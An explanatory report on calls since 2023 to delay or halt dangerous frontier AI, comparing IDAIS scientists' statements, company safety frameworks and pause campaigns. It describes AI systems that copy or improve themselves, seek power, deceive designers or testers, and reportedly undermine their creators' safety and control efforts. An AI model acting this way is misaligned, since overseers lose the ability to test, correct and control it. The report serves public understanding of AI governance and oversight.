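# Expert calls to halt dangerous AI models, and whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments

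## What do a halt, a frontier model and a voluntary commitment mean here?

Since 2023, groups of scientists from several countries have asked the companies that build the most capable AI systems to delay, restrict or stop models that could enable severe harm. Many of these companies have made similar-sounding promises, at government summits and in policies on their own websites, to withhold a model or even stop building it if they cannot reduce its risks. These public promises are called voluntary commitments because no law required the companies to make them. People use the word "halt" for quite different acts, so a few terms need defining before we can judge how closely the promises match the requests and how far the companies keep them.

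### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's o1-preview was one when it came out in September 2024, but by late 2026 it is far behind. Sixteen companies signed a safety pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the pledge. The civil society groups whose statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) instead used the phrase for advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. A model that falls behind the leaders drops out of the companies' definition, but it could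 still meet the campaigners' definition because it can do everything it could do before.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common worries were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI, for instance, found that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, rated the risk "medium", and released the model. The fear about automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors faster than people can understand or control them. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about this.

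Companies turn these worries into rules by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards, delay or stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised, had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" makes existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" opens a new kind of route, and needs safeguards during development. Testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it tasks that test for the relevant ability. A test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is, and seven of the twelve policies that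 METR compared addressed this by committing the company to draw them out.

A red line is stricter than a threshold because it marks something an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, spoke of "red lines" when she welcomed the Seoul pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but she meant points past which development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Nearly all the companies' promises include that condition. Under the Seoul text, a model may have a dangerous capability and still stay within its developer's limits if the safeguards are good enough.

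Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk. Some protect the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, against theft. Others limit what users can get from the model. A company whose model can give dangerous information about pathogens might train it to refuse certain questions, scan conversations for attempts to get round the refusals, and offer the full version only to biologists whose identity the company has checked. Most of these safeguards fail for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot recall the copies.

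A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to release a model to the public. Its safety case might claim that no novice could get real help from the model towards making a weapon. The evidence might include results from outside experts who spent weeks trying to get past the model's refusals, and measurements of how often the company's monitoring catches a bad request. Critics can then challenge any step of the argument. A safety case also shifts the burden of proof, because the developer must show that the model is safe before going ahead, whereas a threshold alone requires it to act only if tests reveal a danger. Several groups want governments to require something similar. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) calls for an independent authority that would make developers demonstrate the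 safety of their most capable systems, including those they use only in-house.

### Four meanings of a halt

The mildest halt is a delayed release, in which the company has built the model but keeps it from the public until the safeguards are ready. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described the Seoul pledge as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their model", in Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The company can still use the model itself during the delay. If the feared capability is automated AI research, a promise to delay release does little to reduce the risk, because the users who matter most are the company's own engineers.

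A company can also stop training one model. In its framework, Meta promises to stop developing a model if it reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. This costs the company more than a delay, because it gives up a model it has already partly paid to train. Work on its other models, and on other companies' models, continues.

A ban on a kind of system applies to the whole industry. In March 2024, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing recommended banning the development of AI that can autonomously replicate or improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators, or that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Under this proposal, developers could still build any other system, however powerful.

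The broadest kind of halt is a pause of the whole frontier, which stops the most advanced AI work everywhere, regardless of any single model's test results. In September 2026, civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, according to Media Rights Agenda. It would last until governments and companies met five conditions, including independent certification before release. In June, Anthropic had proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for less than either. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, which they could do without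 believing that the time for a slowdown had come.

A company can delay a release or stop a training run immediately and on its own. A ban or a general pause also needs its rivals to take part, and almost certainly governments. An executive can therefore sign a call for the means to slow everyone down while continuing to build, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done. The employees attributed this to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says that doing both is wearing two faces.

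### Who writes the document, and what happens if it is ignored

Scientists write statements in their own names and address them mostly to governments. The AGORA archive lists governments as the main addressee of one such text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), and lists the private sector for the Seoul pledge. Governments face no penalty for ignoring a scientists' statement, though the signatories can publish another one or set a deadline. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on limits. A year after the campaign's launch, AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories were still urging governments to open negotiations.

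A pledge at a government event is a promise by companies, with ministers as hosts and witnesses. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The text includes no penalties or inspectors. It requires the companies to report publicly on what they have done, but lets them change their approach if they give reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has helped to convene the scientists' dialogues, welcomed the commitment to "halt" such models and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Separately, 27 nations at the same summit agreed with one another to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

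A frontier safety framework is a policy a company publishes on how its staff will test its models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. The company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and can rewrite the document. For most of the period since 2023, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment and its employees' anger. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in it can also break the law, though the company still chooses the thresholds.

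### Strong promises and kept promises

METR quotes two sentences that show how much the wording can vary. Meta writes that it "will stop development" in the case described above, so it would break that commitment by continuing. xAI introduces its policy as an outline of thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". It could hardly break that sentence, though other parts of its policy are firmer and include conditions for holding back a release.

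How demanding a promise is and whether the company keeps it are therefore separate matters. A company that keeps a weak promise has told the public accurately what to expect, which has some value, but it has done little to protect anyone. If a company breaks a demanding promise, it has given false assurance, but it may have built real safeguards first, and its critics can quote the promise. It isn't obvious which is worse, yet the first company would always rank higher in a table that records only "kept" or "broken".

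Anyone can judge the strength of a promise by reading it, but to judge whether a company kept it, an outsider has to know which tests the company ran, when it ran them, what the results were and who made the decision. Much of that information comes from the companies themselves, in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with their models.

The number of published frameworks doesn't establish how many companies have committed to halting or whether they keep their commitments. By December 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six have both kinds of halt, and one, Cohere's, has neither. On compliance, the Australian government's *Second key update*, a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report,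 describes implementation as sometimes mixed and the commitments as difficult to verify from outside.

Most of these promises are also conditional. A company that promises to stop at a threshold keeps that promise as long as it finds no model over the threshold, and until it finds one, nobody learns whether it would really stop. The company may also change the promise first. The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of abandoning, in 2026, its promise to pause unsafe development. Openly rewriting a policy is different from breaking it, and the Seoul text allows rewriting, but either can leave the public less protected.

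### Main statements and pledges, 2023 to November 2026

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments on safety and security at the White House.
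- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework.
- **31 October 2023:** Scientists at the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford, call for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance.
- **10–11 March 2024:** The dialogue in Beijing proposes red lines for AI development.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments; UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further signatories by February 2025.
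- **5–8 September 2024:** The dialogue in Venice declares AI safety a global public good.
- **22–25 July 2025:** The dialogue in Shanghai warns of deceptive AI systems and asks for verifiable red lines.
- **22 September 2025:** The Global Call for AI Red Lines opens at the UN General Assembly.
- **22 October 2025:** Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
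- **17–19 April 2026:** The dialogue in London warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).
- **4 June 2026:** Anthropic proposes a globally coordinated pause or slowdown.
- **16 July 2026:** An assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts announces the Rome Declaration, the subject of Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.
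- **28 July 2026:** AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*; Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the number of signatories a day later.
- **September 2026:** More than 27 heads of state and government sign "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to which Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responds for the Future of Life Institute.
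- **24 September 2026:** AI Safety Connect and other groups urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement.
- **29 September 2026:** Civil society groups call for a global moratorium on frontier AI; the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives their number.
- **October 2026:** Some 400 scientists ask for an international AI regulator, as reported by Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.
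- **18 November 2026:** The Future of Life Institute publicises a statement by Nobel laureates, company founders and others against Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement.

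## What have the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked developers to do?

Five of the statements in that timeline come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, small meetings at which scientists from China and the West try to agree on how to handle the most serious risks from AI. Four people convened the first one in 2023: Bengio; Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The participants talk for a few days, sign a statement and often present it directly to people in power, as they did in Beijing and Shanghai with senior Chinese officials and company executives. The Safe AI Forum, which now organises the meetings,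 takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own history of the series.

The requests have become more specific over time, but they haven't become steadily stricter. The signatories of the first statement already wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and every copy of it. In 2026, the signatories asked developers at most to delay a release or restrict who could use the model.

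### Oxford: audits, proof of safety and a shutdown

The first dialogue was held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Its statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the announcement from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists nineteen signatories, most of them academics. None worked for a leading AI company.

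Most of the requests were for governments to place duties on developers. A developer would have to register any model above a certain capability level, let independent auditors examine the model's safety and the company's information security, and share its risk assessments with the authorities. It would also have to predict how its systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Regulators could compare these predictions with the results, because a developer whose predictions keep failing doesn't understand its model well enough to vouch for its safety.

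The signatories also wanted red lines. Before deploying a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that the system would not cross them. In the firmer Chinese version of the statement, developers "must" prove this to get the regulators' approval. If a system did cross a line, the rules would require the immediate termination of the system and all its copies. In the same announcement, Russell went beyond the joint text, saying that developers who could not show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

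The statement did not specify the red lines. The shutdown would also be impractical for open-weight models, since nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. The signatories wanted the register to include open-source copies and derivatives, but it would only help governments find copies whose owners had registered them.

The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit safety work in at least the same proportion.

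### Beijing: five red lines

The second dialogue, on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the missing content. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, and its signatories described the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. The rule also covers a system that builds a new one as capable as itself or more so.
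- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
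- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other lines.

The line on power seeking is about what a system does, while the other four are mostly about what it can do or help people do. A model can therefore cross a line about ability while it is still in the laboratory, before it has harmed anyone. It is less clear how safeguards would count. A model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents arguably doesn't increase anyone's ability to make them, so it wouldn't cross the weapons line. But a model that could break into a bank's computers and has learned to refuse is still, on a plain reading, "able" to do it.

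The line on self-improvement depends on the meaning of "approval and assistance". If a company's engineers approve each step while AI systems do most of the research, the company has given approval, but it may not have given assistance, depending on how much human work counts as assistance. This may have looked like a detail in 2024, but it is now close to the centre of the dispute about recursive self-improvement. Other words in the list, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently", are similarly open to interpretation. The signatories knew that the lines were not yet ready to use, and asked for methods to make them measurable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

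The other four lines depend on the deception line. Regulators would check most of the lines by testing, and a good result is worthless if the model can fool its testers.

The burden of proof falls on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories suggested doing this through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Six months later, the signatories in Venice wrote that the science needed to control highly advanced systems did not yet exist. If so, no developer of such a system could meet the Beijing standard, taken literally, and the rule would in effect halt development of these systems until the science caught up. Russell would presumably accept that consequence, but a company could fairly object that the rule is an undeclared ban on the most advanced systems.

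The signatories again asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety research, this time addressing both AI developers and government funders. They did not define safety research. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could probably meet part of the request by relabelling work it already does.

Three senior people from Chinese AI companies signed: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Nobody from a leading American developer signed. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who won a Nobel Prize later that year, signed for the first time.

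### Venice: a procedure for enforcing the lines

Participants spent the third dialogue, in September 2024, looking for ways to stop anyone breaching the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) by FAR.AI, then the parent organisation of the Safe AI Forum. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the meeting. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement, as did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

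Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) contains the full text. As an example of the procedure, suppose a company is building a model that might learn to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The first Beijing red line forbids such copying.

1. Scientists and regulators set an early-warning threshold, a level of ability which indicates that a model may cross a red line or come close to it. In this example, the threshold might be renting a server and installing software on it without human help.
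2. The company tests the model regularly, because the state requires it to. If the model falls below the threshold, limited testing is enough.
3. If the model exceeds the threshold, the company writes a safety case. The signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the company would also have to explain how its incentives and lines of accountability favour safety.
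4. Independent auditors check the company's claims before deployment. They need enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so.
5. The state may also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or deploys it.
6. After release, the company and the authorities keep watching. Automated checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone runs it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

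The early-warning threshold is below the red line because tests are imprecise. The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model", so waiting for clear evidence that a model had crossed the red line would often mean acting too late. For the same reason, they did not think passing tests was enough for an advanced model, and asked for the safety case as well.

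How much of this amounts to a halt depends on the fifth step, which has the weakest wording. States "should" mandate tests and audits, but they "could" require expert approval before further training. According to the statement's opening summary, the safety case is due before deployment. A government could therefore adopt everything the statement firmly recommends and still let a company finish training a model far above the threshold. The signatories did not define deployment either, so it is unclear whether a company would need a safety case before its own engineers started using the model.

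The standard of proof is a harder problem. The signatories pointed to other safety-critical engineering, where developers routinely make such arguments. But an engineer estimating how often a valve will fail can draw on records of thousands of valves, and no comparable record exists of whether advanced AI systems try to copy themselves. At least for a while, "high-confidence" may therefore mean something looser in practice for AI than it does for a nuclear plant.

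Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". That is a fair criticism, but the text is clearer when read with the Beijing statement, to which the signatories refer readers for the red lines. The signatories dropped the earlier request for a third of research budgets and instead proposed international funds for independent research into safety and verification, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. This would take the choice of projects away from the companies, but the signatories would also be asking less of each company.

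### Shanghai: evidence of deception

The Venice procedure works only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, was about deception, which could make that untrue. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and supported this with several examples and case studies. In such research, experimenters typically stage a situation where honesty would hinder a model's goal, and watch whether it misleads the people in charge. If it does, the experiment shows that the model can deceive, but is weaker evidence of propensity, meaning how readily the model would deceive anyone in ordinary use, because the experimenters designed the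 situation to bring the behaviour out. The warning that future systems may escape human control is a forecast, and goes further beyond this evidence.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a group that works on AI safety in China, pointed out that the earlier statements had described the risks as mostly in the future. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, so this is an insider's reading, but comparing the texts supports it.

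Only one of the three requests is mainly for developers. The Dialogues asked them to evaluate an advanced model rigorously and have testers try to make it misbehave before releasing it, and to monitor it before and after deployment. The second request is for governments to agree on verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. The third is for investment in systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safety to a finished model.

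The Shanghai red lines are about actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing lines are about abilities. Companies would probably find the Shanghai approach easier to accept, since they could keep a very capable model as long as it never took those actions. But the authorities could establish a breach only after the model had acted, in a test or in the world. Relying on observed actions seems risky, because the signatories had just presented evidence that models sometimes hide what they are doing.

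The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Two research scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also signed. Around the same time, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signatories had proposed.

### London: delayed release and defenders first

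The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, co-hosted by the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The four founders signed the statement with numerous other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). This time the participants focused on people who misuse AI. They expected that, within a year, criminals, terrorists or even individuals with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged.

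The dialogues' main request is that developers delay the general release of a model when the risk from its cyberattack abilities warrants it. According to the text that Tsinghua AIR published, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for these abilities, and a model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment. During a delay, the developer would give the model to defenders whose identity and purpose it had checked, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. For the models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities, developers would then verify users' identities and monitor for misuse, while protecting users' privacy.

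Defenders get to use a model first because one that can find a flaw in an operating system can help an attacker break in as well as help the maker fix the flaw. The head start only helps if defenders act on it. A software company may be able to send out a fix within days, but a hospital or water utility with old equipment could take far longer to install it. The signatories listed modernising such systems as a long-term task.

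Competition also limits what the delay can achieve. If one developer waits three months and a rival releases a similar model after one, attackers can use the rival's model. The signatories therefore wanted governments to write the thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This is their clearest judgement on voluntary promises, which they regarded as insufficient for this purpose. They did not say whether the compact should be a treaty, matching national laws or contracts between governments and companies, and they did not propose penalties.

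The signatories worried most about open-weight models, because a developer cannot undo their release. For biological risks, they suggested filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, one of the few measures that might still work after people have downloaded a model. They said this was not a lasting solution, but thought it might slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop something better.

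The signatories asked developers to limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to verified users, such as researchers at vetted institutions. The limits would last until society has better defences, such as screening of orders for synthetic DNA, air filtration and systems for spotting outbreaks, and the signatories gave no end date. Developers of open-weight models cannot check their users, so in practice they would have to remove those capabilities or not publish the models. The signatories also proposed levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with early access for the authorities, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone.

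None of these measures would stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The scientists had not necessarily become more lenient, since a delay is a reasonable answer to the threat of criminals using a public model. But the Oxford and Beijing signatories were also worried about systems that nobody could control, and a delay does much less against those.

The London statement does not fit easily with the Beijing one, though. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. If those systems can do so without human help and cause serious losses, they have crossed the 2024 red line on cyberattacks, which no system was supposed to cross. The London statement does not mention red lines, so it is hard to tell whether the signatories think this one still holds.

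### Which requests could a company meet by itself?

Many of these requests are for governments to require developers to act, so a company can accurately reply that its government has not yet asked it to. The table sorts the main requests by how much a willing company could do without waiting for its government.

| Request to developers | Where it appears | What a company could do alone | What states would have to add |
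|---|---|---|---|
| Spend a third of the research budget on safety | Oxford, Beijing | All of it | Public funding in a similar proportion |
| Show that a model will not cross red lines | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Write and publish a safety case | Agreed lines, and an authority to judge the case |
| Accept independent audits | Oxford, Venice | Invite auditors and give them access | A duty on every developer to do the same |
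| Wait for expert approval before further training | Venice, as an option | Wait, though it would choose the experts itself | Independent experts with the power to refuse |
| Delay release and give defenders early access | London | All of it, at the risk that a rival releases first | A legal compact that also covers rivals |
| Shut down every copy of a system that crosses a line | Oxford | All of it, if nobody outside the company has a copy | A joint ability to find and stop other copies |
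| Register powerful models | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Very little | A register |

Some requests to governments have no equivalent for companies. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on an international audit of the seller's home regulations. Because the audit would examine governments rather than companies, a careful company in a badly regulated country could lose access to those markets. The Venice signatories asked states to prepare a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents and to develop ways of checking one another's claims, possibly with mechanisms built into AI chips. The London signatories called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would guard against misuse even if the models' own safeguards failed.

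The middle column also shows that most of the requests do not depend on a diplomatic breakthrough. A company that supports the London proposals could start with its next model. But it cannot remove the disadvantage of going first on its own, and that disadvantage could be large for a delay of several months.

### Do the signatories speak for the field?

What the organisers call consensus statements record agreement among people who accepted an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers who think such risks are remote have less reason to attend. The meetings are also small, and many of the same people return. Of the nineteen who signed at Oxford, eleven signed again in Beijing. Safe AI Forum staff, including its director, Fynn Heide, have also signed. The five statements are therefore much weaker evidence than if five separate groups of scientists had reached the same view.

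According to Tsinghua AIR, more than twenty experts attended the Oxford meeting, but only some of them signed. The others may have disagreed, or their posts may have prevented them from signing, so the few missing names are weak evidence of disagreement.

Supporters have sometimes overstated how new the dialogues' conclusions were. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a Noema article by a co-founder of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, presented the meeting's result as the "first-ever consensus" of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. Eleven months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had already signed a statement at Oxford that calls AI safety a global public good.

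The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, a broader group than the dialogues. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Its leadership overlaps with that of the dialogues, since Bengio chairs the report. The report's breadth gives some support to the view that the risks deserve serious attention. But it is a synthesis of evidence, not a list of demands, so it doesn't show that the field wants a third of research budgets spent on safety, or expert approval before further training. A survey of AI researchers on those proposals would be better evidence than more signatures.

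People can also agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it would require. Dong Ting, who writes on AI governance for a Tsinghua research centre, watched scientists and officials from several countries nod at Hinton's warnings in Shanghai in 2025. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) says such apparent consensus "masks a profound paradox". *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also by Dong, argues for evidence before deployment and independent checks, but adds that politics will still affect where people draw the red lines. The Beijing list supports this. Chinese and American scientists could all sign its ban on systems that "unduly" increase their power, partly because none of them had to decide what "unduly" means.

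I would be wrong to dismiss the signatures altogether on these grounds.

The signatories come from countries whose governments are competing over AI, and some work for companies that would bear the costs, so their agreement is harder to explain by self-interest. The statements may also have been influential even if they aren't representative. Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference for policy, though he is a convener and therefore not a neutral judge.

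Some signatories work for or advise AI companies, but the texts they signed do not oblige those companies to do anything. Bowman is a researcher at Anthropic and does not set its policy, and Hendrycks only advises xAI. Zhang Peng and Tian Tian run their companies and could have put many of the requests into practice themselves.

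## Who has called for a wider halt, and how have governments and critics replied?

The scientists at the London dialogue asked developers to hold back individual models. Other groups, some of them far larger, want limits on all frontier AI, or on one kind of system, regardless of who builds it. These calls differ a good deal in what they would stop and for how long, and one of the six in the table includes no demand to stop anything. News reports tend to describe them all as demands for a pause.

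| Call | Request | Addressee | Signatories | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments if the labs do not act quickly | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | The passing of at least six months |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | Nothing; red lines are meant to last |
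| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Nobody by name | More than 50,000 people soon after its launch | Scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | The signatories request no halt |
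| AI Safety Connect statement, 24 September 2026 | Limit recursive self-improvement | Governments | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by 28 September | The ability to do it safely |
| Moratorium call, 29 September 2026 | Stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Governments, companies and investors | More than 60 organisations and experts | Five conditions, mostly new laws and oversight |

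### What the calls would stop

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter and launched a second big appeal in 2025, according to The Decoder. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the labs to use a six-month pause to write shared safety rules, but no leading lab paused. In April 2023, Members of the European Parliament (2023) promised to write rules for very powerful models into the EU's AI Act, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a global summit. A fixed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has made the systems any safer. Later campaigners mostly called for halts that would end only when a condition was met, which could take decades.

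The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to agree on prohibitions but let them choose which ones. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively and that people were nevertheless giving them more autonomy. Governments would define the lines, scientists would turn them into standards that inspectors can check, and negotiators would eventually produce a binding treaty, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*. The signatories cited the treaties on biological and nuclear weapons as precedents and wanted an independent body to apply the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. The organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, counted ten Nobel laureates among the supporters. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and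 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, also signed.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed a month later. It concerns AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental work. Its signatories want a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a later attempt to work out such a ban as a treaty. Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not proposing "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder. His description fits the first condition, which a developer could in principle meet through research, but not the second, because the public might reject a superintelligence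 that every scientist considered safe. The signatories also didn't say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement. They ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, according to CyberScoop. The worry crosses party lines, though most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of AI. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, did not sign this one, People Matters reported. It also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wanted to give people "social permission" to discuss the subject, a more modest aim than the statement's text suggests.

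AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories made a narrower request, that governments limit recursive self-improvement. They pointed out that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on it. They want governments to use these limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders can verify. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the company's permission. The signatories didn't say how much automation would be too much, so a government that accepted the request would still have to decide that, which is the hardest part.

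The moratorium call of 29 September is the broadest. Most of the other campaigners would let companies go on selling the models they already have, whereas these signatories want sales and deployment to stop too. Under their broad definition of frontier AI, which Media Rights Agenda published, this could take many existing products off the market. Investors would have to pause their financing and disclose how much money they have at stake. Before governments lift the moratorium:

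- independent assessors must certify models before release, and certification must include effective ways to contain and shut down a model;
- companies must disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies must look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for executives as well as firms;
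- governments must prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment;
- governments must strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

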